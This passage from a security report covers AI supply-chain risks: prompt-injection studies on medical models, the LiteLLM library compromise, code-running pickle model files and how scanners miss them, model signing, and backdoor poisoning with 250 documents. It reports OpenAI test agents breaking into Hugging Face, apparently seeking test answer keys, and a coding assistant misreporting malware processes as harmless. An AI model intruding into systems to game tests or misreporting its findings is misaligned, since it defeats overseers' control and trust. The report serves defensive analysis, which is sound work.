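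The draft asks companies to explain how they deal with such threats, and suggests familiar methods such as penetration testing, fuzz testing and encryption. Encryption helps against someone who alters scans on the network, but not against scans altered before they entered the system or training data poisoned before the company bought it.

AAMI CR515:2025 gives manufacturers more specific help in deciding which attacks to consider. It is an American medical technology standards body's document on threat modelling for machine-learning devices. The FDA has not published a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

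### Patching a model after approval

Until recently the FDA treated AI devices as "locked", meaning the model didn't change after authorisation. A significant change usually required a new submission, which slowed improvements and could leave a vulnerable model in use while the company prepared it.

The predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. The FDA first proposed it in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. In this optional plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a further submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the final guidance of August 2025 covers what a plan contains, how it is reviewed under each route to market, and which changes still need a new submission.

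Whether a company can fix a security flaw without asking the FDA first depends largely on where the flaw is. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, a company can usually install a routine security patch without asking. Replacing a faulty library in the tumour software would normally count as a routine patch. Retraining the model can change which tumours it finds, so without a plan for such changes, the company may have to go back to the FDA.

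Suppose the company's plan already includes retraining against altered scans, but allows the release of a new version only if the model still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. (The figures are invented.) The old version finds 94%. After adversarial training, the new one is much harder to fool but finds only 90%, so the company can't release it under the plan. Such a loss is realistic, given how much accuracy models lose on ordinary photographs after adversarial training. The company would have to find a better defence or ask the FDA to accept a lower detection rate in exchange for a model that is harder to fool.

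The company also has to write a plan before an attack happens. It can foresee retraining the model, but it may not foresee needing a different architecture or an input filter. While it waits for a decision, it can warn hospitals, restrict the inputs or switch the function off.

Conversely, a change may get too little scrutiny. Among the changes "unlikely to impact cybersecurity", the FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. This is reasonable for a conventional program, but retraining a model also fits the description exactly, and it can introduce poisoned data or make the model easier to fool. The FDA recommends shorter cybersecurity documentation when such a change needs a submission, and a change that falls under an accepted plan needs no submission. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of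 change. It could close the gap by expecting every plan that covers retraining to include checks on new training data and a repeat of the adversarial tests.

### Generative AI and models from outside suppliers

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance.

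The paper acknowledges that a device maker may have little insight into the model it builds on. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the FDA lists limited visibility into third-party models among the risks of generative devices. Under one proposal, a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information in a master file, which the agency could use when reviewing other companies' devices. This would address the problem of suppliers' trade secrets, which the AI Act leaves unresolved, because the FDA could read the file even if the device maker couldn't. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety on its own, and might have to do so without seeing the file.

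The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinician reviews of a sample of outputs. This approach makes sense for ordinary errors, which recur, but is much weaker against deliberate ones. If clinicians check a random 1% of outputs and an attacker corrupts ten, the clinicians have just under a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing any of the ten, and they might mistake a corrupted output for one of the model's usual errors.

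### Experiments on medical images and advice

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* about adversarial attacks on medical machine learning. They pointed out that people in health care can have a financial motive for such attacks, for instance when an algorithm helps decide what an insurer pays.

More recent experiments use prompt injection, which takes far less technical skill. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested four models that accept both images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Some of the 594 attacks hid instructions in medical images, using text that a human viewer would be unlikely to notice. All four models could be led to give harmful answers, and the attackers needed no access to the models' parameters.

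In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between patients and three commercial language models. Half of the conversations contained injected instructions meant to make the model recommend something unsafe. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), and the effect persisted at follow-up in 75 of them. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs such as thalidomide for pregnant women, 33 of 36 attacks succeeded.

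The team also tested three flagship models in five conversations each. Two gave the unsafe advice in all five conversations, and the third gave it in four. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, but even that rate would be unacceptable for a drug that causes severe birth defects.

These results don't measure the failure rate of an authorised device. The models were general-purpose products without the restrictions a medical company might add, and those in the imaging study date from 2024. The researchers also gave themselves a way to insert the instructions, whereas an attacker in a hospital would first need to get text into an image file or someone else's conversation. Still, the results show that a company can't assume a good general model will ignore such instructions, and a reviewer would have good reason to ask for the same test on any generative device.

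### Has anyone attacked a clinical AI in use?

No adversarial attack on a clinical AI product in use appears to have been publicly documented. The FDA's guidance cites other kinds of security incidents. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals and devices around the world. Flaws in widely used third-party components, known as URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, raised safety concerns about many types of device. In 2020, a ransomware attack on a German hospital forced patients to go elsewhere.

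Some people in the industry think the worry about AI-specific attacks is overdone. In Innolitics' *10x Coffee Talk*, a discussion of the draft guidance at a consultancy for device makers, participants disagreed about whether anyone had seen such an attack on a medical device, and some thought the concern theoretical. Their case is strong. A criminal after money can lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, and has little to gain from making a model miss a tumour. Someone who can alter scans on the hospital's network can probably do worse damage there. A company with a limited security budget would then help patients more by replacing unsupported software than by training its model on altered images.

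However, the record of incidents is biased toward attacks that are easy to notice. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment, while a tumour missed because of a manipulated scan looks like any other missed tumour, so hospitals would rarely have a reason to investigate. Ordinary security measures are also designed for attackers who have to break in, but a planted instruction can arrive in a referral letter that the hospital was expecting.

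For most of the 1,450 authorised devices, ordinary security should come first. An attacker usually has to tamper with the scan before the model sees it, and authenticating the scan blocks that route whatever the model's weaknesses. This argument is much weaker for a device that reads free text from outside the hospital, because an attack takes almost no effort to attempt and the experiments suggest that it often works. The FDA can still require injection tests before the first such device goes on sale.

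### The European rules for the same device

In the European Union, the tumour software would need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products under the medical device rules. Those rules already require protection against unauthorised access. Because the software needs this assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, whose requirements for medical devices apply from August 2028. The notified body will check those requirements in the same assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents for both laws. The AI Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plan. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification. But the medical device rules apply separately, so the notified body may still have to review a retrained model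 before hospitals can use it.

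## A compromised software library, LiteLLM in March 2026

In March 2026, criminals put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a free Python library that many AI products use. The library gave them access to computers running those products, so they didn't have to fool or alter any model.

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language models from different providers through one interface. It can also run as a gateway, a shared server through which a whole company sends its requests. The maker of the hospital tool, for instance, might use it to send each summary to the hosted model for checking. To do this, LiteLLM needs API keys, the secret codes by which providers recognise and bill their customers. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), point out that an attacker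 who compromises such a library can collect these secrets without breaking into the providers themselves. The library is also very widely used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 15 to 20 million installations a week. (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public site from which most Python programmers get their libraries.)

### From a security scanner to the library

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner owned by Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, so an attacker who still held one valid token could have copied the new ones as the team issued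 them.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy automatically when a developer builds a program. A tag is a label such as "0.34.0" that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access to the project can make it point elsewhere. Build systems that had long used the same version therefore began to run the attackers' code. It stole credentials before running the genuine scan, so users saw the usual results. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) gives exposure times of about 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component.

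LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe three weaknesses in their build process. All its steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived publishing credentials, and the scanning step installed Trivy without specifying a version. They believe a compromised Trivy read the credentials during a scan.

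Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports, however, that every build log its researchers sampled from 19 to 24 March shows Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. The malicious version may have run in a build they didn't sample, or on a developer's own computer. Nobody has publicly identified the machine, but the link to Trivy is probably right, because PyPI, which worked with LiteLLM on the response, also attributes the theft to Trivy. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including PyPI credentials.

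### Two and a half hours on 24 March

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A laptop at the AI company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | A researcher posts a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 11:58 | A FutureSearch engineer, Callum McMahon, alerts PyPI |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the public warning from Dholakia's GitHub account |
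| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, so that nobody can install it |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both versions |

McMahon installed LiteLLM indirectly, through a code editor plug-in that depended on it and fetched the newest version. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, but the attackers had mistakenly made it start Python itself, so it kept launching copies until about 11,000 processes froze his laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a transcript of his investigation with an AI coding assistant, shows that he could still easily have missed the cause, since the assistant first told him that the processes were harmless and probably its own.

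Published accounts of how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of download records, gives 46 minutes and puts the quarantine at 11:25. Both figures are almost certainly wrong. PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, reports that it received the first warning 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and acted after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Counted from the 10:39 upload, the first warning arrived at 11:58, which matches the time McMahon wrote to PyPI. He had just downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious file, half an hour after the supposed quarantine.

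An NHS Digital alert (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, and the 27-minute difference remains unexplained. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the longest figure, which runs until the deletion at about 16:00. LiteLLM also advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect, which is sensible because copies can survive in caches after a quarantine.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. This isn't the number of victims, because one company's build system can download a library many times in an hour, and the code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. CloudSEK, a security company, published a list of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets may have been exposed, but The Hacker News (2026) stresses that these are not confirmed victims.

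Very few organisations have confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected them. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, said it was affected and had contained unauthorised activity. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data. Two other confirmed victims, the security company Checkmarx and the European Commission, lost credentials through Trivy, not LiteLLM. Attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the Commission's Amazon cloud account, according to the EU's cybersecurity team.

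### Pinned versions and delayed adoption

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version that a program may install. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. A product pinned to 1.82.6 was safe on 24 March. Pinning Trivy could also have protected LiteLLM's publishing credential, if the credential was stolen during the build process.

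Pinning trivy-action to a version number didn't protect users, because the attackers had changed what the version numbers pointed to. Users needed to pin a hash of the code itself, and even that failed for anyone who had pinned a state from before 9 April 2025. They got the genuine trivy-action code, but it fetched a second component, setup-trivy, by its tag and so ran a malicious copy.

PyPI recommends using a lock file, which records the version and hash of everything a program installs, including libraries that other libraries require. A lock file made before the attack would have kept out both malicious versions. However, a lock file doesn't stop a thief from publishing malware, and a developer who updated the file at noon on 24 March would have recorded the malware's hash. A lock file also protects only the program it belongs to. If a company publishes a library that accepts any recent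 version of LiteLLM, the company's lock file doesn't protect people who install that library.

Another defence is to delay installing new versions. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both LiteLLM versions and Trivy 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours. It would probably not have helped against the moved tags, because the attackers had copied the original dates onto their changes, so a tool that relied on those dates would have treated the code as years old.

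Waiting to install a new version can leave a serious flaw unfixed, so PyPI advises companies to let urgent security updates through. Outside researchers regularly scan PyPI packages for malware without running them in a real product, so detection doesn't depend entirely on someone installing a new version first. Still, malware that is harder to notice might go undetected for more than three days. McMahon's laptop downloaded 1.82.8 six minutes after its release, and he noticed the malware only because it had a bug. A hospital or bank rarely needs a new feature within three days, so the delay is a small inconvenience for the protection it provides.

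### Short-lived publishing credentials

LiteLLM's publishing credential was a long-lived token, so the attackers did not have to use it immediately. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, gives an approved build process a short-lived token. Such a token stolen on 19 March, or even on 23 March, would have expired before the attack on 24 March. But malware that runs inside the publishing step can still use a fresh token immediately, so Dholakia and Jaff also planned to separate scanning from publishing.

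FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack. That is fair for the direct upload in March, but Trusted Publishers did not prevent a second attack in October. LiteLLM had by then adopted it and rebuilt its release process, and on 21 October attackers used that process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They changed the process and triggered the release from one account, approved it from another and deleted records from the third. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone had left in public code in May.

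The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, so a three-day delay before installing new versions would have kept it out. The rule requiring a second person to approve a release did not stop it, because the attackers controlled that person's account.

### Why a valid credential was enough

In March 2026, the attackers had a valid token for the LiteLLM project, so PyPI accepted their files like any other release. PyPI has required publishers to use two-factor authentication since 2024, but a token lets a machine publish without a person confirming a login.

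Checking hashes wouldn't have exposed the fraud either. PyPI provides a hash for whatever file it receives, so the malicious files matched their published hashes. The package's own list of contents also included the file that launched the malware, with its hash. These checks showed that the file had come from LiteLLM's account and hadn't been altered since, but couldn't show that LiteLLM's developers had made it. Digital signatures, including those on model files, have the same weakness if a thief can use the signing key.

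Unlike genuine versions of LiteLLM, the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 had no release or tag in the project's public code repository, so anyone who looked there for the matching source code would have found nothing.

### Build provenance under SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework for recording which source code, build service and build process produced a file, lets a computer check that comparison. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it, which makes it harder to forge. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

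A user who accepted LiteLLM only with a signed record from its official build process would have rejected both March versions, because the attackers had bypassed that process. This protection works only if every genuine release comes with such a record, since otherwise a missing record would not indicate tampering. Users must also check the record, which the framework does not force them to do.

Provenance would have helped much less against Trivy 0.69.4. The attackers changed the build instructions so that Trivy's own release process fetched malicious source code and compiled it, so a truthful record would have named the right project and build service. GitHub's advisory even lists an item labelled "0.69.4-signature" among the malicious files. The changed instructions were not on the project's main branch, so users might have caught the release if they had accepted only builds of reviewed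 code from that branch. SLSA has a separate set of levels for how a project controls changes to its source.

The October attack left a clue of this kind. Build records for LiteLLM's container image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real project, "BerriAI/litellm". Software checking for an exact match would have rejected the image, but a person glancing at the record could easily miss the hyphen.

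### NIST's secure development practices

NIST's voluntary Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, recommends that software producers separate and protect their development environments, limit access to code, check the components they acquire, give users a way to verify releases and keep provenance data. Separate environments would have kept a malicious scanner away from LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and might have limited the original break-in at Aqua Security.

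The framework leaves most of the details to the producer, including how long a publishing token may last and how many days to wait before adopting a new version. A company could write a policy for each practice and still give its scanner access to more than 200 secrets. A producer's good practice also wouldn't stop a customer from installing a malicious version once someone had published it.

SP 800-218A, from 2024, extends the framework to generative AI and large general-purpose models. It adds practices such as checking training data for tampering and protecting model parameters from theft. These would not have stopped the attack at any step between Trivy and LiteLLM's users, because the attackers used no technique specific to AI. The parameter protections could still matter afterwards, since the malware collected cloud credentials, some of which may have given access to the storage where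 a company kept its models. The framework's older, general practices did address the weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff found, which is a reason for AI regulators to cover ordinary software security as well.

### What a regulated firm had to do that day

If the maker of the hospital tool hears of the attack at 2 p.m., its engineers first have to find out which computers installed either malicious version. An SBOM search can find LiteLLM in the finished product, but it wouldn't cover a plug-in on a developer's laptop like McMahon's. The engineers also need the installation records from build servers and staff computers, going back to 10:39.

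Firms could not rely on LiteLLM's own page for news, because the attackers had closed the warning there. Boost Security later examined 334 comments below the warning and found that 293 were automated thank-you messages. The official Python advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), appeared at 16:15, three hours after the quarantine. A firm that waits for such advisories before acting would have lost most of the working day.

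The company should disconnect each affected machine, preserve the evidence and rebuild the machine from a clean copy. Deleting the library isn't enough, because the malware tried to install a second program that would remain on the machine. It also tried to spread between servers managed with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers.

The company then has to replace every secret the machine could reach, including model providers' keys, database passwords and credentials for the hospitals' systems. This requires a list of those secrets, which few companies could compile quickly if they didn't already have one. The Trivy team's experience shows that the company should issue new credentials only from clean machines and revoke the old ones together, so that an attacker can't use an old credential that still works to steal a new one.

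While that work goes on, the company also has to search its logs for signs that the attackers have already used the credentials, and ask suppliers, including the firm behind the hosted model, whether they installed the same versions. If it finds signs that anyone reached patient records, it must tell the hospitals and check its legal deadlines for reporting. A bank would also have to check its supervisor's deadlines. In July the FBI warned that associates of the attackers would probably use stolen credentials long after the theft, so a key that the company overlooked in March could still give them access months later.

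## Downloaded model files that can run hidden code

Anyone who installs a library such as LiteLLM knows that it will run code on their computer. Loading a model can also run code, even though a model consists mostly of numbers, because one common file format for models also contains instructions that the computer follows while it loads the file. An attacker who uploads such a file can run code on the machine of anyone who loads it, without first stealing a publishing token.

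### Why loading a model can execute code

To share a model, its developer has to save objects in a computer's memory as a file. Python, the main language for using AI models, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. It can preserve almost any Python object, because the file stores instructions for rebuilding the object as well as the numbers inside it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that when someone loads the file, a small interpreter within Python follows these instructions one after another.

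Most of the instructions in a pickle file are harmless steps, such as creating a list and adding items to it. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values from the file. Genuine model files need these calls, for instance to turn stored numbers back into a layer of the network. But pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file may name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the operating system. The commands run while the file is loading, before the model processes any input.

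Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, they have found files that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the computer. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on the site use pickle.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers and metadata, such as each array's name and shape. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file, because the code that arranges them into a working network comes from a library the user already has. Independent auditors have reviewed the format. It protects only against code in the file, so a backdoor in the model's parameters would survive in safetensors just as it would in pickle.

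### How common pickle files still are

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. They looked at repositories (the folders where publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle format.

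By then, repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). That figure overstates the danger, since about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of those users may never have loaded the pickle file. Repositories with pickle alone still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

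So many repositories contain both formats because most publishers never switched deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of safetensors adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. After the conversion, 98.7% of the repositories kept their old PyTorch files. (PyTorch, the main library for building models, traditionally saves them with pickle.)

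Pickle seems to be much less common in newer repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. It left out older repositories, which people continue to download, and identified pickle files by scan results and loading tests, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. The two studies therefore don't show that use fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year. Well-known publishers also use pickle. The most popular of the new pickle files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

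A regulated company could refuse pickle files. Software can enforce a rule such as "load only safetensors", which works even if nobody recognises an attack. If the hospital tool's model existed only as pickle, the company could convert it. Conversion involves loading the original once, so the engineers should do it on an isolated computer. They should check the file against the developer's published hash before converting it, then record a new hash, because the converted file will not match the published one.

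### Restricted loaders

Companies that must use pickle can load it with a program that permits only approved functions. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. The approach is sound, but some legitimate models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that PyTorch would block.

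Some library developers have responded by switching the protection off. The text-processing library flair does so in its loading function, and one model that depends on it has had more than a million downloads. A user who follows that model's documentation therefore loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which uses each library's source code to work out a list of approved functions for that library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. It did better than PyTorch's loader on the same models, but users who can't load about one harmless model in five will still be tempted to turn the protection off.

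### What scanners miss

A scanner checks a file for suspicious functions without running it. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays their results next to the files, so a user can see a warning before downloading.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. It named the technique "nullifAI". The files used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why the scanner missed them. The files were also broken, but Python follows pickle instructions in order, so malicious code near the beginning can run before Python reaches the error. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain attacks, records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and that Picklescan's developers improved its handling of broken files.

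The two models were probably not very dangerous in practice. PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open files with that compression, so a user who followed the normal steps would only have seen an error message. But the case showed that a file without a warning could still be malicious.

Qin and colleagues later tested three scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling. They took seven files from earlier research. The pickle instructions in these files sit where a machine learning library finds them but a scanner doesn't, and none of the three scanners could scan any of the files. Qin and colleagues also built two examples of a new attack. PickleScan flagged both, ModelScan reported both as clean, and Fickling couldn't read them.

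False alarms are a problem too:

| Scanner | Share of test files it could scan | Share of scanned harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These rates come from an unusual sample. Nearly all the harmless files lacked a valid Hugging Face scan result, and the site had labelled the rest "unsafe", so the scanners might do better on ordinary files. Hugging Face's own labels are not very informative either. Of 8,859 recent files with a result, the site marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

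Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure), and a scanner catches it but also flags 25.4% of the harmless files. The scanner raises about 254 false alarms for each real one. An engineer who has already dismissed 200 of them will probably dismiss the next alarm too.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' proposed scanner, works out what a file would do when loaded, without letting it do anything dangerous. A language model then judges whether those actions make sense for rebuilding a model. In their test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, which would reduce the 254 false alarms to about 7. This is an improvement, but 92 files are too few to rule out a miss rate of 3%, even for the kinds of attack in the test. An attacker could also try prompt injection on the scanner, because its language model reads text that the attacker may have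 written.

A rule that only requires companies to scan every model before use is therefore weak. A company could comply with a scanner that can't read the file, or with one that flags nearly everything and whose warnings staff have learned to ignore.

### When a deleted publisher's name becomes free

Even a company that avoids pickle can load the wrong model. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by publisher and model name, in the form "Publisher/Model". If a publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe this weakness in *Model Namespace Reuse*, based on their research for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

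If the developer of the hospital tool's model had simply deleted its account, the next download would fail and the tool's engineers would notice. But if another company had bought the developer and moved the model to its own account before the old account was deleted, Hugging Face would redirect requests from the old address to the new one. The tool would continue to work, so nobody would have a reason to update the name in its code. If a stranger then registered the old name, the redirect would stop and the tool would receive the stranger's model.

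Saraf and Balassiano found such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which companies run AI models. In each case they registered a name, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it through the service. This gave them access to the computing environment where the model ran, although on Google's service that environment was a container with limited scope. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register.

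Google has scanned its catalogue daily for abandoned models since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. That helps Google's customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

They recommend requesting a specific saved version of a model, which Hugging Face identifies by a hash. A stranger who takes over the model's name can't produce different files with the same hash, so the request fails instead of returning the wrong model. For sensitive systems, they advise keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Both measures cost little, and a hospital or bank has little reason to let a model change without its knowledge.

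### Signing a model

Pinning a version ensures that the company gets the same files each time, but it doesn't establish who made them. Digital signatures can do this. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free signing tool that handles models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for the signatures.

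Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including settings and other accompanying files.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

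If an attacker changes a single setting in the hospital tool's model, the hash of the settings file no longer matches the manifest, and the check fails. The attacker could write a new manifest with the new hash, but would need the publisher's approval to sign it.

Publishers can sign a model with a private key, but they have to guard the key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by linthe signature to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. It confirms the signer's login, issues a certificate that expires within minutes and records the signature in a public log. To check the signature, the user specifies the identity and provider they expect, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The user has to get the expected identity from a source they trust, because if they accept whatever name accompanies the download, an attacker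 can sign a malicious model with their own account and pass the check.

The clearest adopter is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the specification. A paper on model signing from the Coalition for Secure AI (March 2026), an industry group, also uses NVIDIA as its example. There appears to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face.

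Customers also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks that a download is intact, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate procedure that requires the customer to install another tool. A regulator who wanted signing to have an effect would need to require both the signature and a check before the model is loaded. An ETSI standard already requires developers to publish hashes of their models, but these also help only customers who compare them with their downloaded files.

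A valid signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Google (2025) says the tool is meant to verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". But the check will also succeed if those developers sign a pickle file that steals passwords. The signature alone also doesn't record how the publisher made the model, which is the kind of information SLSA provides for software.

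### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Users of public models mostly depend on the site that hosts them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July. Companies that had downloaded models or datasets from the site needed to know whether the agents had changed any of them.

Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The finding about the packages is stronger because it rests on a positive check, while the finding about the models depends on how thoroughly Hugging Face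 searched and whether its logs would have shown a change.

Hugging Face added more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company later found that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The names and contents of the five datasets suggest a link to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of cybersecurity tests for AI. Hugging Face had first described the datasets as answer keys but softened this on 30 July, according to the commentary *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

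The hosted models were therefore probably intact. The agents seem to have been looking for test solutions, which they could read without altering anything. Hugging Face reconstructed their actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the company that was attacked, and the next intruder may want to change a model. Stolen credentials could make that possible, as in the LiteLLM attack. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens as well.

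Hashes displayed on the site would be of limited help after such an intrusion, because someone who could replace a model might also be able to replace its hash. A company that had recorded its model's hash before July could compare it with the hosted file without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Anyone with a signed model could likewise check its signature, unless the intruder had reached the publisher's signing account.

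## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A valid signature on a safetensors file shows that the developer approved the model, but the developer may not know everything the model has learned. Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. The developer of the hospital tool's open-weight model could have trained it on pages that an attacker wrote to poison it, and then signed it in good faith.

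In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted the usual assumption in earlier studies that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That assumption implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, covering all four sizes, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They trained the rest, all of the two smaller sizes, on either half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500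 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

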